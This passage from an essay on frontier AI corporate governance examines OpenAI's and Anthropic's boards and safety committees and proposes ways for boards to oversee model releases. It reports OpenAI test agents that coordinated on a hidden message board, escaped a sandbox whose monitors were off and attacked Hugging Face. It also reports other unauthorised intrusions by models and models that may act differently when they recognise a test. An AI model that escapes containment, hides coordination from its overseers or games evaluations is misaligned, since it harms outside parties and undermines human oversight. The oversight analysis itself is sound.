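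WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. Toner said much the same in December 2023, when she described the problem as one of trust (Robison, 2023). Half of McCauley's list concerns safety reviews, but the directors were objecting to what Altman had told them about the reviews, not claiming that a particular model was dangerous. Toner later said on a podcast that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). Directors who can't rely on such information have a safety problem even if every model so far has been harmless.

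David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, made a similar point. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was necessary, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right, but Murati's testimony suggests that GPT-4 Turbo went through a review.

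OpenAI has never published WilmerHale's full report. Taylor told reporters that the review had found "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Zilis testified that she was troubled by how little the public learned. The two directors overseeing the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which raises a question about their independence, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt it.

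At the OpenAI trial, Altman called his dismissal one of the most painful moments of his life, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers focused on how little the directors had checked. Murati, who had wanted Altman back, testified that the problems continued after his return and that he told people what they wanted to hear.

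### Who chose the new directors

On 21 November 2023, Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about who should replace the directors. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* describes the messages, which became an exhibit at the trial. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

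By the evening, Altman was proposing Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was clever but "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman was not enthusiastic either, but he said he would accept it to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night. Nadella later testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions.

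The first three board members were therefore chosen mainly because both sides could accept them. Altman cannot have been keen on D'Angelo, who had just voted to dismiss him. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him for the board before. She also recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him. Standing mattered too, since everyone under discussion had a prominent career, but Greene's was not enough to get her a seat.

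In March 2024, OpenAI added Altman and three others to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former chief lawyer at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann. OpenAI emphasised the three new directors' experience of leading large organisations and dealing with regulators, which the old board had lacked.

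None of the four safety researchers the old board had considered got a seat. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he hadn't suggested anyone with a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was worried by the new directors' lack of similar safety experience.

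## Who sits on the boards of frontier AI companies, and what can they see?

OpenAI's old board considered the researcher Paul Christiano for a seat in 2023, but deadlocked over whom to add. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) until 2021, joined the board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. Enron and Theranos seem unlikely to have recruited a director who gave such warnings in public.

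### OpenAI's overlapping boards

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held only 26 per cent of the shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

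Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors make up the company's board. The other two, Christiano and Zico Kolter, attend its meetings as non-voting observers. After reviewing the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required, among other conditions, that at least two Foundation directors be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

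Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a single board, which had seven directors after its most recently announced appointment. Most directors at both companies come from business and finance.

| Director | Board | Background | Executive role or known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paul Christiano** | OpenAI Foundation only | AI safety research | Former OpenAI employee; advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he stays out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations |
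| **Zico Kolter** | OpenAI Foundation only | AI research | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| **Dario Amodei** | Anthropic | AI research | Chief executive and co-founder; Daniela Amodei's brother |
| **Paul Nakasone** | OpenAI, both | Military and security | Retired general |
| **Sam Altman** | OpenAI, both | Technology business | Chief executive; has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
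| **Bret Taylor** | OpenAI, both (chairman) | Technology business | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| **Adam D'Angelo** | OpenAI, both | Technology business | Runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer |
| **Daniela Amodei** | Anthropic | Technology business | President and co-founder; Dario Amodei's sister |
| **Jay Kreps** | Anthropic | Technology business | Co-founded the data company Confluent |
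| **Reed Hastings** | Anthropic | Technology business | Co-founded Netflix |
| **Adebayo Ogunlesi** | OpenAI, both | Finance | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| **David Vélez** | OpenAI, both | Finance | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| **Robin Vince** | OpenAI, both | Finance | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| **Yasmin Razavi** | Anthropic | Finance | Partner at Spark Capital, an Anthropic investor |
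| **Chris Liddell** | Anthropic | Finance and government | Former finance chief of Microsoft; White House official in Trump's first term |
| **Sue Desmond-Hellmann** | OpenAI, both | Medicine | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
| **Vas Narasimhan** | Anthropic | Medicine | Runs the drug company Novartis |
| **Nicole Seligman** | OpenAI, both | Law | Former chief lawyer at Sony |

The two OpenAI directors who know the most about AI safety are the two without a vote on the company's board. Their influence comes from the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee.

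Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found that six of the ten directors before Christiano joined, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six sit on the company's board and hold six of its nine votes. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that most of that board would be independent, but the board decides whether a director's outside interests matter.

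A stock exchange's independence test would probably not be much stricter. If OpenAI were listed in New York, BNY could pay it around $400 million a year before Vince stopped counting as independent, because the limit is 2 per cent of BNY's revenue, which is roughly $20 billion. It isn't obvious how such a tie would influence him. The head of a company that uses OpenAI's models may want better ones sooner, but a bank also has a great deal to lose from an unsafe model. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he has experience assessing risk, though in finance.

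Even the Foundation has a large financial interest in the company. Not For Private Gain's more cautious estimate put its stake at roughly $190 billion by mid-2026. The agreements with the attorneys general address this by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The stock exchange's rules on boards would then apply, but OpenAI might qualify for the exemption for companies with a controlling owner, because the Foundation appoints every director.

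### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the Trust's job is to choose directors and to advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. The Trust appointed Narasimhan, and TokenFeed reports that Trust-appointed directors now hold a majority of the seats.

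This majority gives the Trust more formal power over Dario Amodei than anyone outside management had over Elizabeth Holmes after 2014. But Anthropic said when it announced the Trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust's chairman, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, from national security. A third, the law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and has since stepped down to work for Anthropic (Anthropic). He properly left the Trust before taking the job, and nothing suggests that the prospect of it influenced him as a trustee. Still, trustees who might want to work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

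The Trust's access to information about the company is harder to judge than its power to appoint directors. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and has since revised, the chief executive and one other executive decided whether a more capable model had adequate safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trustees. Neither body had a formal veto under the policy, although the board could always use its general authority over management. There is little public information on what the directors and trustees read or whether they ever objected.

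### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At the other three companies, one or two founders can outvote all other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent at Meta, where he is both chairman and chief executive. SpaceX has owned the AI company xAI since February 2026, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has held a large majority of its votes.

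Alphabet differs from Meta and SpaceX because neither of its founders is chief executive. Page and Brin could dismiss its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but nobody can outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX. In that respect, Meta and SpaceX resemble Theranos after Holmes received 100 votes per share.

Their boards have also included well-known people. In 2025, Alphabet's directors included the computer scientist John Hennessy, who was chairman, and the Nobel-winning chemist Frances Arnold. Meta's included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Dana White, who runs a mixed martial arts league. SpaceX's have included Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk's.

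Alphabet and Meta publish audited accounts and must have independent audit committees, so outsiders can scrutinize them far more closely than they could Theranos. But these protections mostly concern money. Unlike OpenAI's arrangements, neither company's 2025 safety framework gave a committee of directors the power to stop a release.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

Altman was a member of OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) set up to recommend safety measures to the board. He was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with Kolter as chairman and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. It is now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and Christiano has joined it.

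OpenAI made several commitments about the committee in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and later in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and its Delaware counterpart. The public can check only some of these commitments.

| What OpenAI promised | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The committee can delay or stop a release | Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays |
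| Management briefs the committee on safety tests before major releases and reports to it regularly | The committee reviewed the tests of the model o1 in 2024; outsiders don't know what it heard about the incidents of 2026 |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Critics found no sign by September 2026 of staff working on oversight |
| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Kolter and Christiano |
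| On safety, the company's directors consider only the mission | Outsiders can't observe this |

Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence that the committee has an effect. He said that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, that these requests had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. By comparison, the boards of Enron and Wirecard seem to have refused management very little. But Kolter did not say when or why the committee acted, so the delays could have been two days to finish some paperwork or two months over a dangerous model.

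It is also unclear exactly what the committee may control. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include everything the committee's members do and decide, which seems to give them wide discretion. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained how it interprets the term.

The committee's members are part-time, and at least four of the company's nine directors run other companies. Asked about research staff, Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation has little reason to build a second laboratory. But the committee needs someone to read the test results for it, and if only the company's employees do so, the committee depends on the people whose work it reviews. Christiano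 probably helps more here than another famous person would, because he can read the results himself.

The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, the committee may have lost one of its main sources of independent-minded analysis.

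### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince the same day.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI described the agents' actions in its technical report as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

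- On 12 May, the agents began to exchange messages on an improvised message board. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of these messages that month but didn't grasp what they meant.
- On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the hacking tests. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
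- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, about a week after the attack.

Kolter testified about the committee's powers on 12 May, the day the agents started using the message board. The committee's remit on paper covers development as well as release, but the delays he described were all to releases. The attack came from models under test, including one that OpenAI intended only for internal research, so a committee that waited for a request to approve a release could have missed the whole episode.

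Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part before the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the sandbox's earlier failures. OpenAI said in July that the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the findings and planned improvements to security, monitoring and alignment. The technical report covers similar material in more detail, and none of its headings concerns the board.

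The gap may lie in how OpenAI reports incidents internally. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, staff who detect a possible safety incident should assess how serious it is and notify "appropriate internal teams". That passage doesn't mention the directors, though it refers to a more detailed plan that may do so. If staff tell directors only about incidents they consider serious, the directors would have heard nothing on 27 June, because the staff had judged the activity harmless enough to continue.

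This information asymmetry differs from the one at Theranos, where Holmes hid what she knew. There is no evidence that Altman or anyone else in management knew about the message board and hid it from the directors. The relevant facts were scattered among several teams, so if a director had asked Altman in early July whether OpenAI's agents had escaped, he could have sincerely answered no.

A director might have learned more by asking a narrower question, such as which tests ran without monitoring. OpenAI normally uses a second system to monitor its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has since acknowledged that these monitors did not run on the tests in question. The answer would have revealed that weakness, though not the attack. But a part-time director might reasonably have assumed that the monitors were running, because OpenAI had published an article in March 2026 on the importance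 of monitoring agents inside the company.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from management's decisions. Those decisions are the right focus for a board, because people decided to turn off safeguards and to resume the tests on 7 July, and a board exists to oversee such decisions. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries.

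Anthropic and Meta also found in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain blames mistakes an outside supplier made in setting up those tests, and considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. It is also unclear what the directors of Anthropic and Meta knew, or when.

### Other tests of the directors

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

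Somebody at OpenAI was therefore willing to give up a planned release because of a bad test result, which counts in the company's favour. It is unclear whether the directors were involved, and Christiano had been on the committee for less than three weeks. Management may have cancelled the release before the committee had to consider it, perhaps expecting a refusal. Such deterrence would still be a success for oversight, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a case in which the committee had no influence.

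*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. No public account appears to show when OpenAI's directors heard. If they knew before September, they share responsibility for the delay. If they found out only in September, the reports they received left out something important. Or OpenAI itself may have discovered the breach late, in which case the main failure was in monitoring.

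California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. No court has ruled on the allegations. Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and further safeguards once the public can use it. The document explains what management does about risk, but finding out what the directors asked about it would take minutes or testimony. The lawsuit may produce some, as investors' suits did at Theranos. California's attorney general can also ask OpenAI's leaders directly, because they agreed during the restructuring to meet his office regularly.

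On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's reply points to a weakness in any oversight centred on releases. If a company keeps a model for its own use, directors may never have to vote on it, even if staff run thousands of copies. OpenAI's older safety framework covers internal use, but the framework it wrote to comply with the law mostly concerns models it has released. The Axios report does not show whether the employees took their doubts to a director. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its safety teams would have regular contact with the committee, so committee members should have been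 able to hear such doubts before a journalist did.

### Compared with Enron, Theranos and Wirecard

OpenAI's safety committee knows more about AI safety than Theranos's board knew about blood testing. Kolter and Christiano can judge whether a safety test measures what management says it does, whereas the Theranos directors with medical backgrounds lacked the expertise to judge blood analysers in this way. Anthropic's outside directors have no comparable background in AI safety, although Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Dario Amodei, who is also on the board, is an AI researcher and can help the other directors understand the technology, but they can't rely on his knowledge to check his own decisions.

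The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic also have more power than Theranos's did in its last years. No shareholder can outvote OpenAI's Foundation. No shareholder could outvote its predecessor in 2023 either, but the board still gave way when staff threatened to leave. Of OpenAI's present directors, only D'Angelo and Altman were on the board before that dispute. The rest were, in effect, co-opted after Altman had survived a dismissal. That doesn't make them loyal to him, but they all know that the last board to dismiss him had to take him back.

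The boards of frontier AI companies look more like Wirecard's supervisory board before it hired KPMG in how much they can see. They have strong formal rights, a committee covering the relevant subject and, as far as outsiders can tell, very few staff of their own. Two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack within about five weeks of its disclosure, whereas Theranos went far longer without an independent investigation. But it isn't clear whether OpenAI's committee controlled the inquiries into the attack, as Wirecard's board controlled KPMG's.

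OpenAI describes its governance as the most strongly mission-focused in the industry, and when Christiano joined, OpenAI Foundation wrote that it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano was encouraged that the other members of the committee, the board and management took the risks seriously. He had only just arrived, but he had little reason to flatter anyone, because he had just written that OpenAI was not on track. He also wrote that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, the committee deserves some credit for the two delays, but outsiders still can't see most of how it has handled the events since May.

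## How should an AI company compose its board?

Most proposals for AI companies' boards come from banking, aviation and other industries with a longer record of accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. On governance, the median company scored 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best published commitment on every point would have scored 75 per cent. The gap was much smaller for technical analysis of risk, where there are few good methods to copy. The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

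Each of the main proposals answers a failure at one of the companies described so far, or a weakness that researchers have measured.

| Proposal | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| **The chief executive does not control who joins the board** | Nearly all of Theranos's outside directors came through Shultz, who adored Holmes |
| **Several directors can read the technical evidence** | Mattis couldn't evaluate the blood tests himself |
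| **Directors have enough time and few other seats** | Busy boards responded less to poor results |
| **Directors have no consulting fees and little or no equity** | Enron paid two of its directors for consulting |
| **The board regularly meets without management** | Enron's board did not do so routinely |
| **Directors can talk directly to safety staff and outside evaluators** | Holmes was Mattis's only source on the devices |
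| **The board has a budget for its own tests** | Wirecard's board got no proper check of the cash until it hired KPMG |
| **An internal audit team reports to the board** | Enron's directors relied on controls that nobody was applying properly |
| **Staff can warn the board safely** | Tyler Shultz resigned and took his warning to his grandfather |
| **Nobody can remove a director for dissent** | McCauley testified that Altman falsely quoted her as saying that Toner should leave OpenAI's board |

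The proposals about how the board gets information probably matter more than those about who the directors are. Wirecard's board had members who understood finance, but it learned little until it commissioned its own investigation.

### Choosing and paying directors

A nominating committee of outside directors is the usual way to stop a chief executive from picking the board. Enron had one, but the company was paying the committee's chairman. A stronger safeguard is to let a board fill its own vacancies. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue that this would make a board that advises a company on AI ethics more independent, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. But someone still has to choose the first members. Google picked two controversial people for its ethics board, and the staff petitions that followed contributed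 to the board's failure.

A body that appoints its own members may also be accountable to nobody. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School make this criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, where investors provide the money but do not have the final say on how much profit to sacrifice for the mission (Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026)). According to the abstract on LexBlog, the only earlier experiment was at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. The concern about accountability is reasonable, although one company is weak evidence that such guardians would fail elsewhere.

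The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out a related gap at Anthropic. The trustees who choose directors elect one another for one-year terms. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but probably not those who allowed an unsafe but profitable release.

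One-year terms also make it easy to drop a dissenter without formally removing anyone. Longer fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, would protect trustees and directors better. But a bad appointee would also stay longer, so an outside authority such as an attorney general could have the right to object before an appointment takes effect.

Expertise is harder to arrange. Hambrick and colleagues argue that other directors can easily dismiss a lone sceptic, which suggests that a board needs at least two people who can interpret safety tests. Most people with this skill have worked for an AI company or hope to. Paul Christiano, for example, helped to develop a standard method of training language models while he worked at OpenAI. A ban on all past ties would exclude many of the people best able to find a flaw. It makes more sense to ban current shareholdings and contracts,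 and to pair a former insider with somebody from a field such as aviation safety, who will not take the industry's habits for granted.

These directors also need time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A committee that reviews each one properly would complete more than three large reviews a year and also handle any incidents in between. A director would find that workload difficult to combine with running another company.

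A fixed fee is safer for directors than a large shareholding, because a director who owns many shares may lose money from a delay. For employees and executives, *Amoral Drift* suggests share awards that grow if the company meets safety goals and shrink if accidents happen. Whoever measures safety would then control people's pay, and *Amoral Drift* prefers an outside referee to a board that may itself drift from its mission. It also objects that such awards typically pay out after three years, while the worst dangers might be decades away. Christiano's warning of a possible catastrophe within three years makes that objection weaker than it seemed in 2025, although bonuses would no longer matter after a catastrophe.

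### The board's own sources

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fullest case for a team of internal auditors, employees who check whether the company's risk management works and who report to the board instead of the executives. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are.

Schuett gives four reasons why a company's safety tests may be misleading:

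- the company may not have tested for a particular danger at all;
- behaviour in a laboratory may not predict behaviour in the world;
- the people who build a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result without realising it; and
- a capable model might behave well only because it recognises the test.

Auditors can examine the choice of tests and challenge how staff interpret the results. Yet when Stelling and colleagues assessed the published policies of twelve companies, they gave seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, a score of zero for internal audit.

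According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors can examine a model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) or the way the company makes decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay current longer, but can miss what happens in practice. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it hadn't fixed.

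Schuett warns that internal auditors slow decisions down, that executives may find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This limits how many people see the most sensitive material and adds some independence. The board should also decide the head of audit's pay and dismissal, so that the job doesn't depend on the executives being audited.

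Outside evaluators can do useful work even with restricted access. The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, relying mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions. Apollo Research received limited access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models to look for scheming. But none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A board with its own budget could commission some of this work and have the evaluators report to the directors.

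Staff often know about a problem before any evaluator does. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs that a model seeks power, but whose research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. Internal auditors could hear the complaint in confidence and take it to the board. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored let staff report breaches anonymously and promised protection from retaliation. It also let them complain to the directors about the executive in charge of the policy. OpenAI's equivalent mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

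Meetings without management should be on the calendar every time, so that no director has to ask for one.

### A release on Friday

In an invented example, management asks the board on Monday to approve releasing a new model on Friday. The directors receive 30 slides. The model passed all 12 tests for dangerous abilities, and an outside evaluator found no serious problem. Experts tried 300 times to get the model to give instructions for a biological weapon and failed every time. A competitor plans to release a similar model next week.

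Suppose a board relies on slides to decide whether to approve a release. It meets by video for an hour, and the head of safety presents the slides while the chief executive listens. One director asks whether the safety team is comfortable, and the head of safety says it is. Another asks about a competitor. Nobody lies, and every figure on the slides is correct. The board approves the release unanimously.

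A board with its own sources starts asking questions on Monday afternoon.

| Management's claim | What the board asks, and whom | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The model passed 12 tests** | Internal audit: which version took each test, and did anybody drop or repeat one? | A required test is missing or out of date |
| **The outside evaluator found no serious problem** | The evaluator: may we have your full report, and what could you not examine? | The evaluator could not examine one of the main dangers |
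| **All 300 attempts failed** | A second outside team, paid by the board: can you succeed in two days? | The team succeeds and the company has no fix |
| **The safety team is comfortable** | Several researchers, without their managers: what worries you most? | Somebody has a specific, serious objection that nobody has answered |
| **The safeguards are ready** | Security staff: where does monitoring not run, and what has gone wrong so far? | The company is relying on a safeguard that does not work yet |

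By Wednesday evening, internal audit has found that two of the 12 tests used a three-week-old version of the model, which engineers have since trained further to improve its work on long tasks. The outside evaluator had four days and never saw the model's reasoning. Two researchers say separately that the model's reasoning sometimes includes remarks that it is probably being tested.

The version due for release has passed only ten tests, and the model may have behaved well in some of those because it recognised them as tests. None of this proves that the model is dangerous, but the board refuses to approve Friday's release. It tells management to repeat the two tests and give the evaluator access to the reasoning, and schedules another meeting in ten days. If the new results are good, the company has lost ten days; if they are unclear, the board can allow a release to a small group of customers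 or with some abilities switched off.

The board can do all this in a week only because it prepared earlier. Gomez and colleagues report that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so the auditors must already know how the company runs its tests. The second outside team needs a contract and secure access in advance. Before they hear about a competitor's plans, the directors should also write down what would make them refuse. Management chose the Friday deadline, so the board can move it.

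### Safety is not a bank balance

Wirecard's auditors could ask a bank whether it held the company's money, and the bank would know. Nobody can be that certain about whether a new AI model is safe, including the people who built it.

Even if each of the 300 failed attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 300 would still fail about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a success rate of just under 1 per cent. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 similar attempts after release might succeed. To bring the limit down to one success in 10,000 attempts, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Even that result would mean little if real attackers used different methods.

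Outsiders have even more difficulty, and Brundage et al. (2026) write that they lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A board that commissions a second opinion may get two honest reports that disagree, as Eichelmann did when KPMG and EY argued about Wirecard's cash. He could test whether the money was there by asking for a transfer, but there is no equivalent test for a model's safety.

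The comparison with fraud is still useful for claims about matters of record, such as whether staff ran a test, which version they used and whether a monitor was switched on. A director can check these almost as easily as a bank balance. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests in question. A board should check these facts first. Although they can't show that a model is safe, the board should not accept that it is if the records are bad.

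### Honest error

At an AI company, managers who mislead the board because they believe their own reassuring reports are probably a greater danger than managers who knowingly hide the truth. The people who test a model may have worked on it for months and may want to see it released. One team may know that a monitor was off, and another that an agent behaved strangely, without anyone connecting the two facts.

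Deliberate deception is still possible. OpenAI's former directors accused Altman of making false statements about safety reviews, and executives have a motive to exaggerate before a sale of shares. But a board that looks only for lies will miss the mistakes that an honest chief executive can make.

Directors therefore need to examine how staff reached a conclusion as well as whether staff believe it. Schuett suggests that internal auditors try to predict the results of later tests from earlier ones. If the predictions are often wrong, directors should put less weight on the tests. Directors could also ask a few researchers to argue against each release, and make sure finding a flaw helps a researcher's career.

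This makes refusal easier in one respect. A board can postpone a release on a reasonable doubt because it accuses nobody by doing so, whereas it needs strong evidence to dismiss a finance chief for fraud. It may also have to act earlier than the directors of a failing company. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) drew lessons and a "dire warning" from the turmoil at OpenAI. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that if AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

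A vote on the day of release may also come too late, because staff will already have been using the model inside the company. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might have AI that can fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. A board should therefore also have to approve a model before the company uses it to research its successors. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards of companies using AI to improve itself are already exposed to liability under Delaware's duty of oversight.

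### Candour and fame

A chief executive may tell a tough board less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Ferreira and Li (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that AI could make this worse, because an executive who can get private advice from an AI model needs the directors' advice less and so has less reason to share information with them.

In the earlier invented example, the executive told the board about a plan as long as the chance that the board would intervene was below one third. If AI can supply most of the advice, and the board's contribution is therefore worth 4 instead of 10, that limit falls to about 13 per cent. A friendly board that intervenes one time in five would no longer hear about the plan.

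In Ferreira and Li's model, companies respond by making their boards less independent to restore the flow of information, and chief executives become harder to remove. Directors who use AI recover only part of the loss. An AI company would do better to keep its board independent and give it other sources of information. Directors still need some tact, because junior researchers will stop mentioning small doubts if every question turns into an investigation. Those doubts are valuable at a company where honest error is the main danger.

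Famous directors can help a board in ways that auditors can't. A retired general or former minister can reach a senior official quickly when a model turns out to be dangerous, and the official will probably listen. A well-known director's resignation also makes news, so the threat of it gives them leverage over management. But Mattis used his standing to help Theranos with regulators who had good reason to doubt it. A company can reasonably give a seat or two to such people, provided they don't displace people who can understand the test results.

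### When the board is right and loses

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how market pressure leads companies to abandon their social aims. Hart and Zingales worried mainly about shareholders. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders want profit as much as any investor, and can also stop the company from working. In 2023, Altman told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

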